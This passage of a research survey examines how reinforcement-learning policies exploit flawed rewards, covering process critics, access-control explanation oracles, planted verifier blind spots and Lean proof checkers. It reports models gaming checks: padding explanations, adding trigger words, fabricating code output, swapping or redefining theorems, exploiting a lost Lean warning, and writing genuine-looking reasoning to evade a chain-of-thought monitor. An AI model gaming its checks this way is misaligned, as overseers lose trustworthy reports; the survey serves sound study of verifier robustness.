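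Some developers keep both signals but count the critic's score only after the answer passes. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, do this for programming, with a method that an earlier version of the paper called Posterior-GRPO. The reward is

format + outcome + (outcome × process)

The format score is 1 if the output has the required layout. The outcome score is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The process score is a critic's rating of the entire reasoning, from 0 to 1. A correctly laid out program earns at least 2 if it passes and exactly 1 if it fails, so a high process score cannot make up for a failed test.

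When Fan and colleagues simply added the three terms, the process score rose to nearly 1 within 50 training steps while performance stagnated. With the gate, the score rose slowly and performance improved. The gated policy averaged 58.5% accuracy on several programming benchmarks, compared with 54.9% for training on outcomes alone and 50.4% for the starting policy. On three mathematics benchmarks, a policy trained with the gate averaged 51.5%, compared with 48.0% for one trained without the critic. If the AIME benchmark has its usual 30 problems, two additional correct answers there account for about two thirds of that lead.

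These results measure whether answers are right, not whether the reasoning is valid. On the team's own test of 219 pairs, the critic picked the sounder of two lines of reasoning only 62.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The gate prevents the critic from rewarding failed programs, but the critic's preferences still determine how passing programs are ranked.

In the "largest x" problem, dividing by x − 2 and carefully splitting into cases both lead to the right answer, 3. Suppose the policy writes four solutions of each kind, and the critic scores the ones that divide 0.95 and the careful ones 0.93. All eight pass the gate. GRPO's scaling turns the 0.02 gap into +1 for the faulty solutions and −1 for the careful ones, so the gated reward pushes the policy toward the faulty division as strongly as a larger gap would. Training on answers alone would have ignored this problem, because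 all eight answers are right. Fan and colleagues present learning from such problems as an advantage of their method, and it is one if the critic ranks the solutions correctly.

### An accepted error under each formula

The table below uses the same problem to show which exploits a formula can remove. Its middle column repeats the padding example from the start of this section. In the last column, both solutions have three steps and end in 3. The critic scores the first step 0.98 and the last step 0.96 in both solutions. It scores the middle step 0.95 if that step is the faulty division and 0.93 if it is the careful split.

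| Formula | Reward gained from five padding steps | Reward gained from the faulty division |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Clip (η = 0.85) | 0 | 0 |
| Delta | 0 | 0.02, credited to that step |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0.02 |
| Scores minus their average | 0 | 0 |

Four of the formulas give no extra reward for padding. Taking the minimum also removed the incentive to plan without calculating. Cheng and colleagues spread the baseline over tokens instead of steps, which stopped their policy from merging all its steps into one. Empty replies are harder to prevent because their lowest score is still good and Clip doesn't penalize them, so the reward needs some check that the policy solved the problem.

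None of the formulas gives the careful solution an advantage. They use only the step scores and, in some cases, the final answer, and neither counts against a wrong step that scores at least as well as the valid step it replaces and leads to the same answer. Clip and subtracting the average give the two solutions equal reward, so they don't make the error more common relative to careful work. If the question asks for all values of x, the answer check rejects x = 3 and the faulty division loses reward. If it asks for the largest x, the critic has to score the division lower, and a marking scheme that asks for the case x = 2 could make it do so.

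## Experiments where the correctness of the reasoning can be computed exactly

Counting subtle errors requires knowing which steps are wrong, and in most training runs nobody knows this. Checks of the final answer can miss errors like the division by x − 2, and people or stronger models may miss the same ones as the critic. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a task small enough for a program to work out the truth about every possible case, but such tasks look much less like real mathematics.

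### An oracle for reasons

The preprint *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* computes the correctness of reasoning exactly for access-control rules, which decide, for example, whether an AI agent may send a certain email. Each set of rules, called a gate, uses ten features of a request, such as the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains credentials. The first matching rule allows or blocks the request. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, or contexts, and a program can compute the gate's decision for all of them.

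The policy receives the rules, the context and the decision, and writes an explanation of the decision in two to four sentences. A set of features is *sufficient* if their current values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is a *minimal sufficient reason* if removing any one feature breaks the guarantee. Ten features form only 1,024 sets, so a program called the oracle can check them all and list every minimal sufficient reason for every decision.

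A second program picks out the features that an explanation cites. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. Recall is the largest share of any single minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers. The exact score is

2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

minus penalties for naming the wrong decision or writing too much.

Suppose a gate blocks a message if it contains credentials and is going to a public website, which is one of four kinds of destination, and allows all other messages. The only minimal sufficient reason for blocking a message is that it contains credentials and is going to a public website.

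| Features the explanation cites | Precision | Recall | Exact score | Sufficiency proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials and destination | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Credentials only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| All ten | 0.2 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The *sufficiency proxy* is a common substitute for an exact score in research on explanations. It measures how often the decision stays the same when the cited features keep their values and the others vary. The proxy gives the same score to the precise explanation and the one that lists every feature. It also scores the full list above an explanation that names one real cause and nothing else.

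### Auditing the verifiers before training

The research team built seven degraded verifiers, each with one fault. Before any training, they compared each verifier with the exact score on prepared explanations, some precise and others incomplete, padded or wrong. *Selection error* is the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations whose exact scores differ, counting a tie as half. Perfect ranking gives a selection error of 0, and random ranking gives 0.5.

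| Verifier | Its fault | Selection error |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.504 |
| Sufficiency proxy | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.208 |
| Recall-only proxy | Measures recall without precision | 0.132 |
| Noise | Misreads whether each feature is cited, with a chance of 5%, 15% or 30% | 0.043, 0.143, 0.308 |
| Coarse taxonomy | Can't distinguish related features, such as three facts about the message | 0.030 |
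| Stale policy | Works from a gate with one rule missing | 0.023 to 0.042 |
| LLM judge | Uses a language model to pick out the cited features | 0.090 |

The judge's value comes from a second audit, on the kind of gates used in training. In that audit, the recall-only proxy did worse than before, at 0.193, and the sufficiency proxy did about the same as before, at 0.209.

The audit also gives the sign of the gap, which is the average difference between the verifier's score and the exact score. An *optimistic* verifier scores explanations too high on average, and a *pessimistic* one scores them too low. Both measures differ from ordinary accuracy. Deleting one important rule changed 10% of the gate's decisions but gave a selection error of only 0.042, so a verifier can be wrong about many decisions and still rank explanations almost correctly.

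### Padding that the verifier ignores

The team then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter policy, for 150 steps against each verifier. The oracle scored every explanation, but its scores did not affect training. The starting policy, which had already learned from example explanations, had a true score of 0.731 on 96 contexts from gates outside the training set. Where the table shows two values, they come from two runs.

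| Verifier used in training | Sign of the gap | True score after training | Features cited near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | none | 0.838, 0.905 | 3.9, 3.8 |
| LLM judge | pessimistic | 0.865 | 4.2 |
| Stale policy | pessimistic | 0.875, 0.840 | 3.3, 4.5 |
| Coarse taxonomy | optimistic | 0.844, 0.806 | 4.2, 5.4 |
| Noise, 5% | pessimistic | 0.821 | 3.8 |
| Noise, 15% | pessimistic | 0.678, 0.648 | 4.3, 4.5 |
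| Noise, 30% | pessimistic | 0.641 | 4.5 |
| Outcome-only | optimistic | 0.714 | 4.6 |
| Recall-only proxy | optimistic | 0.692 | 7.4 |
| Sufficiency proxy | optimistic | 0.667, 0.639 | 7.5, 8.6 |

Training on the exact score raised the true score to 0.871 on average. Training on the sufficiency proxy lowered the true score to 0.667 in the first run, while the proxy score was 0.940. The drops in the two sufficiency runs are about 2.4 and 3.3 standard errors, based on the paper's standard errors and treating the before and after measurements as independent, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

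The policy had learned to cite more features. In one late example, it cited eight features to explain why a gate had blocked an intern's email. Only three of them mattered, so precision was 3/8. The exact score was 0.55, while the proxy score was 1.00.

The invented gate shows that training favors padding because it scores higher than an incomplete explanation. A policy that isn't sure which features matter will write many incomplete explanations, but it can get a full score by citing every feature. Padding only ties with a perfect explanation, and a tie alone should not make an error more common relative to correct work.

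The irrelevant reasons are subtle errors, and their number grew. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one sufficiency run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, while the explanations got slightly shorter, so a developer watching only for longer explanations would have missed the change. This is the most direct evidence so far that training can increase the number of subtle errors as well as change their mix. However, the blind spot was an obvious gap in a formula, which the policy could exploit by naming one more feature. A learned critic's blind spots may be much harder for a policy to find.

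### The judge that did no harm

The policy trained with the language-model judge, Claude Haiku, ended at 0.865, level with the exact-score runs. Early in training the judge's scores were too high (0.884 against a true 0.731), so the team had informally expected trouble. The audit suggested otherwise, because the judge's scores were slightly too low overall and it ranked explanations well.

I would not infer much about critics in general from this result, because it comes from a single run and the judge never had to assess reasoning. The judge only had to identify which features a text cites, and the oracle decided which of them mattered.

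The outcome-only verifier failed differently. Because nearly every explanation named the right decision, nearly all got the same reward, and the policy received no update in 137 of the 150 steps.

### How well the result holds up

The team summarized its 13 runs with degraded verifiers in a formula:

damage ≈ β · (selection error) · (share of steps that changed the policy)

Damage is the average final score of the exact-score runs minus the given run's final score. The paper bases its claim that optimistic verifiers do 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones on the fitted β, which was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones.

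That claim depends heavily on the last factor. Fitting the same 13 runs with selection error alone gives slopes of 0.60 for optimistic verifiers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones, which reverses the order. The outcome-only run, which had few updates, accounts for the reversal, and without it the optimistic slope is 1.01. The 15% noise did about as much total damage (0.19 and 0.22) as the sufficiency proxy (0.20 and 0.23), and the two had similar selection errors on the training gates.

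In practice, noise is easier to notice. The noisy verifier scored the policy too low, which would alert a developer to a problem, whereas the sufficiency proxy rated the explanations as near-perfect.

The team repeated the experiment with rewritten training code on other hardware, varying the model, the numerical precision and the initial training. Damage was positive in all ten further sufficiency runs and exceeded two standard errors in seven. But it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original two runs. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, including precision and the number of trained parameters, but none accounted for it. Damage is measured relative to exact-score training, so a positive value can mean either that a policy got worse or that it improved less.

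With a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, a better starting policy raised the damage from 0.017 to 0.087. This fits Gupta and Joshi's point that a policy must be able to produce an error before it can exploit it. However, a stronger Qwen starting policy showed no such increase.

The experiment also covers only one narrow task, and no policy had more than 4 billion parameters. The score is exact only for what its formula measures. On 80 contexts from real access-control policies, the padding policy had the highest average score of the six policies, 0.779, compared with 0.728 for the untrained model. The margins of error overlap, but listing nearly everything clearly did little to lower the score on these contexts.

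### Random errors and systematic ones

The damage from noise seems to conflict with other work that finds noisy rewards tolerable. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* distinguishes two kinds of verifier error, which helps in comparing these results. An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct. An error is *systematic*, as a blind spot is, if its probability depends on the question and on what the output contains.

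Suppose a verifier accepts all correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If it accepts wrong answers at random, every kind of wrong answer gets an average reward of 0.1. If it instead always accepts one kind of mistake that makes up a tenth of wrong answers, that mistake gets the same reward as a correct answer, although the verifier's error rate is the same.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, worked out how much learning signal survives one kind of random error. They trained policies to write short programs and, with probability p, reversed the test results of a whole group of attempts at the same problem. The usual group comparison gives each attempt an advantage A. A reversal turns A into −A, so the average is

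(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A

At p = 0.2, the signal keeps its correct direction and 60% of its strength. With Qwen3 8B, noise of up to 20% lowered performance by less than 1 percentage point, though the 95% interval at 20% includes a loss of almost 3 points. Performance dropped substantially at 40% noise, where only a fifth of the signal remains.

Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up in training, and they state that this doesn't model persistent blind spots. They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether a program would pass. The policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a peak score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 from real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the reward from the judge kept rising. There was only one run with each judge, but the decline with the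 smaller judge is what we would expect to see if the policy were exploiting systematic errors.

Random noise can also do harm. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, added false acceptances and rejections to the rewards of two small Qwen models learning grade-school mathematics. Sampling more solutions per problem didn't close the resulting gap in accuracy. According to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, the false rejections did more damage than the false acceptances. Noise rates aren't directly comparable across studies. In the access-control experiment, for example, a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features alters about 80% of explanations.

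### What decides between a delay and a collapse

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* planted systematic errors in an exact checker for sums of decimal numbers and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. When the checker had no errors, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Moderate random noise slowed training but hardly changed the final result.

Systematic false rejections also caused only a delay. In the most extreme case, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to evade the language detector with repetitive English words. A policy can learn to avoid systematic rejections but not random ones, which may partly explain why the false rejections in the grade-school study did so much harm.

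When the checker systematically accepted wrong answers close to the right one, accuracy improved and then stalled below its normal level. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. The policy therefore made fewer errors than at the start, but the checker missed almost all of those that remained. This matches the central prediction, and correctness here was known exactly. However, the checker judged only final answers, and the researchers had deliberately given it the blind spot.

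In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy added it to mostly sound arithmetic, and accuracy again stalled. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because the policy wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output.

The paper measures this with *conditional advantage*. It takes all outputs that contain the trigger and averages how much better or worse they are than other attempts at the same problem, according to the exact checker. Tests with many three-token phrases gave this pattern:

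| Outputs with the trigger are | Trigger common at the start | Trigger rare at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Better than average | Accuracy stalls | Trigger spreads and accuracy stalls |
| Worse than average | Accuracy collapses | Trigger fades, with little effect |

A blind spot is therefore tolerable if the policy rarely produces the error and the error usually comes with bad work that loses reward elsewhere. The false-acceptance rate alone is a poor predictor of how much harm a blind spot does. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer halves the accepted range, but it led to worse results than accepting them on both sides, probably because it pushes all answers in one direction.

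Using the exact checker in one step out of ten largely repaired the stalled runs, but preventing the collapse required using it in every second step. Even in the repaired runs, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

### A blind spot that nobody planted

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a loophole in an ordinary test. The model sees descriptions of trains and has to find a rule for which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". The usual verifier only checks that the rule labels the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any rule.

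To detect this, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and applied the same answer again. An answer that only lists names then fails, while a real rule still works. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one with the usual verifier and one with the renaming test. With the usual verifier, the reward and the score under renaming rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the score under renaming levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renaming test as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

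This is strong evidence that the loophole caused the behaviour, although it comes from one pair of runs. The pattern is less consistent in released models. GPT-5 nano used such shortcuts in 368 of 1,000 tasks, but GPT-5 did so in only 4. Helff and colleagues report no shortcuts in models trained without verifiable rewards, but two of the three OLMo models trained with them also used none.

Some of the lists were easy to spot. Others had the form of a rule, with a variable and a condition, but the condition only listed individual cars. Someone reading quickly could mistake these for real rules, so they are closer to subtle errors than to empty replies.

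### Errors that many problems share

The reweighting argument treats each problem separately and predicts that an accepted error with the same reward as a correct answer keeps the same probability relative to that answer as before training. But real policies use the same parameters for every problem. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) used a tiny model that multiplies single digits to test what difference this makes. There are 64 problems and 100 possible answers, so they could compute the probability of every answer exactly throughout training.

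For each problem, their checker accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the checker's error rate fixed. At the start, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong, averaged over the problems.

| | Each problem has its own accepted wrong answer | All 64 problems share one |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers that are wrong, after training | 2.5% | 16.0% |
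| True accuracy after training | 97.4% | 84.0% |

The 16.0% figure has a standard error of 5 points, so this result doesn't show that the shared error grew. But at three times the learning rate, the shared error rose by 60 points on average and increased in all ten runs. At the highest learning rates, even the unshared errors grew. When the researchers gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing an error no longer mattered.

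Their explanation is that each update also affects other problems. Accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. An error accepted on few problems therefore tends to become less likely even on those problems.

If the same holds for larger models, an answer check that penalizes dividing by x − 2 when the question asks for all values of x could also make that step rarer when the question asks only for the largest. A critic that passes the step in every problem does not train the policy to avoid it in any of them.

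Li and colleagues suggest this could explain why studies disagree about whether training amplifies errors the checker accepts. By their account, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that most of the wrong programs a trained model wrote were ones its starting model already produced, whereas in other studies such errors multiplied. Li and colleagues also compared repairs to the checker that each removed the same number of false acceptances. True accuracy after training differed by up to 38 points, depending on whether the repair removed mistakes that the model repeated across problems.

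## Formal proof checkers: wrong statements and loopholes

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, and several research groups now use its verdict as a training reward. Most use Lean. A Lean file contains a theorem statement, with hypotheses and a conclusion, followed by a proof. Users usually write the proof as a list of *tactics*, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "split into cases". Lean expands the tactics into a complete formal argument, and the *kernel*, a small program at its core, checks every inference. Users can write the placeholder "sorry" for a missing part of a proof, which Lean accepts with a warning.

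The kernel rejects the division by x − 2, because cancelling this factor requires a proof that it isn't zero, which is impossible if x can be 2. But if someone adds the hypothesis x ≠ 2 when translating the problem into Lean, the cancellation is valid and the kernel rightly accepts the proof that x = 3. The root x = 2 is still lost, but the error is now in the statement.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that the kernel guarantees only that a given proof establishes a given formal statement. This leaves two gaps. One is *misformalization*, where the formal statement differs in meaning from the informal claim it is meant to express. The other is a *checker loophole*, a way to get a proof file accepted even though it doesn't prove the intended theorem.

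Automatic checks on about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks produced 4,833 warnings. About 400 of these came with mechanical proof of a fault, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. The versions overlap, so these counts are not an error rate.

### Two ways to state the wrong theorem

In Lean's natural numbers, a subtraction that would go below 0 gives 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. A translator who uses natural numbers where the problem needs integers can change which claims are true.

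| Claim, for all a and b | Integers | Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| (a − b) + b = a | True | False: a = 2, b = 3 gives 3 |
| a − b ≥ 0 | False: a = 2, b = 3 gives −1 | True |

In the first row, a correct theorem becomes impossible to prove, so a policy gets no reward for it. In the second, a false claim becomes provable, and the policy gets full reward for proving it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found several cases in two benchmarks where this kind of subtraction changed the problem. Lean has similar conventions for other operations, such as defining 2/0 as 0.

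Contradictory hypotheses do more damage, because they make every conclusion provable. Suppose a problem's condition is x > 3 or x < 2, and the translator writes "and" instead of "or". Together, x > 3 and x < 2 imply that 3 < 2, which is false, and in standard logic a falsehood implies anything. Lean will then accept a proof that x = 100. The kernel is right to accept it, because the theorem covers only numbers that meet both conditions, and no number does.

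An earlier formal version of one problem in CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, had contradictory hypotheses, so a trivial proof was enough. The problem needed N to be the smallest period of W, and the formal version said that no smaller number was a period. But Lean could easily prove that a smaller period existed, presumably because shifting W by 0 places leaves it unchanged.

A wrong statement can also look very similar to the right one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean statements, all of which compile, for the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set K attains its maximum. In the correct version, some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. Another version omits the hypothesis that K is not empty, which makes it false. The last swaps the quantifiers, so that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivially true because x can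 be y.

The paper argues that the trivial version is the most likely to survive because it is provable. The selection argument applies here too, with the prover as the filter. Suppose that out of 100 translations, 70 are faithful, 20 are false and 10 are trivially true, and that the prover proves half of the faithful ones, none of the false ones and all of the trivial ones. The share of misformalizations falls from 30% of the translations to 22% of the proved theorems (10 of 45), but all of the remaining ones are trivially true.

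### Rewarding a translator for code that compiles

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to translate theorem statements from ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, into Lean. The reward depended only on whether the translation compiled. A theorem whose statement is just "True" compiles, so it gets the same reward as a faithful translation. A language-model judge measured how often the translations matched the original meaning, but its scores didn't affect this reward. The policy learned to write statements that compiled but did not match the original.

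The same reward would allow less obvious shortcuts. For example, if the original claim is that the first n odd numbers add up to n² for every n, a translator could fix n at 3 and state only that 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. This statement compiles, is true, and resembles the original.

Anwar and colleagues then added a critic, another 7-billion-parameter model, which read the policy's reasoning but not its final translation. The policy received a higher reward when the critic found no sign of gaming. Empty or mismatched translations still spread, but more slowly. The policy wrote reasoning that looked genuine and included correct intermediate steps, then gave a translation that exploited the reward. The critic's accuracy had already been falling before its verdict counted toward the reward, so pressure from the critic explains only part of this. The critic also had an obvious blind spot, because it never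 saw the translation.

Even without training, a policy can drift toward code that merely compiles. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built from GPT-5.2 that drafts a translation, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. On 227 statements from university textbooks, 198 of its translations (87.2%) compiled, but only 131 (57.7%) also satisfied two language-model judges, which compared the meaning with the original.

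Three human reviewers then read all 67 rejected translations and, by majority vote, judged 54 wrong and 13 faithful. So at least 27% of the translations that compiled were misformalized. Lean's feedback accounted for most of the agent's gain in compiling, but nearly half of that gain came from translations that failed the check on meaning. Feedback therefore increased the number of both faithful translations and wrong ones that compile. Many of the wrong ones may replace drafts that would have failed to compile, so the agent isn't necessarily wrong more often overall.

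Some misformalizations are subtle errors in serious attempts. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) includes one that Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, wrote for Brahmagupta's formula, which gives the area of a quadrilateral whose corners lie on a circle. The agent's version assumed that a number K equaled the combined area of the triangles that make up the quadrilateral, and replaced the circle with a condition on angles. It then correctly proved the formula for K. A benchmark that only checks whether the file compiles would count this as a success.

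### Proof files that change the question

Even if people write the theorem statement, the policy may be able to change what it means. The Chinese company Meituan trained a 560-billion-parameter model to write Lean proofs. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) reports that the model's pass rate jumped around training step 80.

The reward depended on whether the file compiled and whether the target theorem was unchanged. The policy was allowed to edit the rest of the file, partly so that it could add helper lemmas. The team read the passing files and found nine kinds of exploit, which fall into four groups.

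| What the file changes | Kinds found | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem, by swapping in a trivial one with the same name | 1 | Compare the proved statement with the original |
| The assumptions, by adding axioms or premises | 2 | List what the proof depends on and allow only standard axioms |
| The meaning of terms in the theorem | 3 | Keep the definitions where the policy can't edit them |
| How Lean processes the file, for example by stopping it early | 3 | Allow only approved commands and confirm that Lean compiled the theorem |

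A policy can use a loophole to make the formal statement wrong. If it redefines a term, the theorem's text stays the same but its meaning changes, and the kernel then verifies a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

The team repaired all nine with a single program that converts each proof file into a syntax tree and compares it strictly with the original problem. They added this check to the reward and resumed training from step 80. The table compares the policy trained with the old reward and the one trained with the repaired reward, on 1,024 training problems.

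| Checks passed | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Also, theorem unchanged | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Also, syntax tree accepted | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

With the old reward, 713 (71%) of the 999 proofs that passed both original checks were fake. The policy trained with that reward also produced far fewer valid proofs than the one trained with the repaired reward. The team gives no counts for step 80, so we can't tell whether the number of valid proofs fell or just didn't grow.

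The fakes were also concentrated where the original checks couldn't detect them. Of the 717 compiling files that failed at some later stage, the comparison of theorems caught 4, or 0.6%. With the repaired reward, it caught 13 of 216, or 6%. The counts are small, but the difference is in the expected direction. Most of the exploits are crude, although a reader could easily miss a redefined term in a long file.

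The repaired policy still wrote 203 files that passed the old checks and failed the new one. Some may result from behavior it learned before step 80, and the strict comparison may also reject harmless edits. The same tool supplied the reward and the measurement, so any exploit it misses would count as a valid proof in the table.

### A missing proof that Lean did not report

Another loophole came from a fault in Lean itself. One of its tactics searches the library for a way to finish a proof and can leave a placeholder behind. Lean normally warns about placeholders, but according to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, versions before 4.20.0 could lose this warning. A file could then appear to succeed even though its theorem had never gone through the normal kernel check.

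DeepSeek disclosed in its own report that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model it trained with reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs, exploited this fault under Lean 4.9.0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues identify at least three affected proofs among the successes claimed for the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 models. The 7B model wrote two of them for problems in PutnamBench, a benchmark based on a university mathematics competition.

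The problem was larger when other researchers sampled more proofs. Bodla and Yang (*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, 2026) ran the same model under Lean 4.15.0, which still had the fault. For every proof that compiled, they had Lean list the axioms the theorem depended on. Lean records a placeholder as a special axiom, so this axiom appears in the list for an unfinished proof even when the warning is missing. The table gives the number of PutnamBench problems solved, out of 659.

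| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent samples | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Taking four times as many independent samples added one real solution and doubled the false ones from 4 to 8. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar pattern in code, where extra attempts went mostly to problems that the model couldn't solve. Tree search, which uses the compiler's results to decide where to look next, produced more real solutions and more false ones. These are single runs with small counts, and Bodla and Yang don't attribute the difference to the search method.

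The audit supports only a weaker version of Ammanamanchi and colleagues' conclusion that provers trained with reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Bodla and Yang tested two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, and found no such placeholder in any of the provers' successful proofs. It's unclear whether these models could have learned the exploit, because their training may have used different checks or versions of Lean.

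Even DeepSeek's model succeeded with the exploit only on PutnamBench. On one physics benchmark, it wrote something similar for 1 of 200 problems, and none of those attempts compiled. Bodla and Yang suggest that the model didn't know formal physics well enough to build the surrounding code.

### Rewards for individual tactics

A proof that fails at the last tactic earns the same reward as one that fails at the first. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, address this by using Lean as a step-level critic. If the whole proof passes, every tactic scores 1. If it fails, each tactic before the first error scores d₁, and the rest score d₂, even if Lean finds no fault with some of them. The training signal for a tactic is

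(tactic's score) − (share of attempts at this problem that succeeded)

which the algorithm applies to the tactic's first token, on top of the usual signal for the whole proof.

With 64 attempts per problem, training with this method raised one model's success rate on MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, from 56.7% to 59.2%. Its success rate on ProofNet barely changed, from 19.1% to 19.0%. A second model gained less than a percentage point on each benchmark. Kim and Yun report that the method also beat training on whole-proof verdicts alone in most settings.

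A learned critic can accept an invalid tactic because it resembles a familiar one. Lean doesn't make that mistake, but it does accept valid tactics that are useless. If every attempt at a problem fails, the success rate is 0, and when d₁ is positive, training reinforces every tactic before the first error, including those that make no progress. This leaves some room for the exploit Cheng and colleagues saw, in which a policy wrote harmless steps and never solved the problem. The risk is smaller here because each tactic receives only its own score, so padding doesn't increase the reward of earlier tactics. Kim and Yun tried passing rewards back from later tactics and found that it made training unstable.

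Other researchers want learned critics for formal proofs, partly to give credit for partial progress. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tests how well existing models would do this job. It has 250 pairs, each with a correct proof and an incorrect one, divided equally among five types of error. Examples include a small change to a correct proof and a wrong proof with comments that defend it.

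To succeed on a pair, a model had to pick the correct proof in both orders. Random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the first proof would score 0%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 59.8%. Models specialized in writing Lean proofs scored at most 24.4%, so skill at writing proofs evidently doesn't carry over to judging them. If a learned critic like these supplied the reward for partial progress, it would bring back the blind spots that Lean removes. However, every pair includes a fully correct proof, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a critic can tell a promising failed proof from a hopeless one.

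### Auditing proofs and statements

For proofs, Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using a patched version of Lean, checking the axioms behind each theorem, and verifying proofs as strictly as possible during training. The Lean community has released a tool, comparator, that allows only a conservative set of axioms and rejects risky tactics. One such tactic runs compiled code and accepts the result without checking it. Any compiler bug is therefore a possible loophole, and known bugs have already led to proofs of false statements.

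Strict rules also reject some legitimate proofs, such as an example in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* that uses this tactic to compute that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. No single check is enough. An axiom list doesn't show whether a file has redefined a term, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that comparator doesn't address faults below the level of tactics, such as the lost warning.

Statements are harder to audit because they have to match what someone meant. Automatic checks can look for contradictory hypotheses, counterexamples and risky subtractions, but a statement can pass them all and still be the wrong theorem. Some researchers translate the Lean code back into English and compare it with the original. *FormalRx* (2026) warns that translating back can hide an error in the Lean code. For example, a model given a slightly wrong formula may write the familiar theorem instead.

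Most current audits therefore add language-model judges. *Sage* (2026) requires a statement to compile and an independent judge to approve it in all four votes. It also checks whether the translator put the problem's answer into the statement. *MathAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of graduate-level mathematics, likewise counts a statement as correct only if it compiles and is faithful. It notes that researchers tested earlier measures of faithfulness mainly on easier material.

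Zhang and colleagues compared the verdicts of their two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with those of people. On 59 translations by another system, the automatic verdict matched the human majority 54 times (91.5%). Most of its mistakes were in rejecting faithful translations. They also used Lean to search for proofs that two accepted translations of the same statement were equivalent, and found one for 113 of 183 pairs. The other 70 remain undecided, because a failed search doesn't show that two statements differ.

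A judge's approval is weaker evidence that a translation is correct if the translator has already selected its output to get that approval. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, the policy could call a language-model judge while translating and revise its work until the judge approved. The paper then used the same kind of check to measure the results. On CombiBench, access to the tools raised the score from 83% to 97%, where a problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts passes. Much of this gain may be real, but some of it could come from translations that satisfied the judge without being correct. The paper also replaced benchmark statements that failed its check with translations by its own model, so the model was tested partly on statements it had written.

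### How far formal checking solves the problem

Rewards from a proof assistant are close to perfectly accurate and free of reward hacking if people have checked the statement, the policy can't edit the definitions, and the software has no loopholes. A policy that divides by x − 2 without justification then gets no reward, however plausible the step looks. Ulusan and colleagues describe these rewards as "perfectly accurate" and free of reward hacking without those conditions, but *LongCat-Flash-Prover* is a clear counterexample to that general claim. Loopholes are still easier to repair than blind spots in a learned critic, because a developer can often forbid a whole class of them with a fixed rule.

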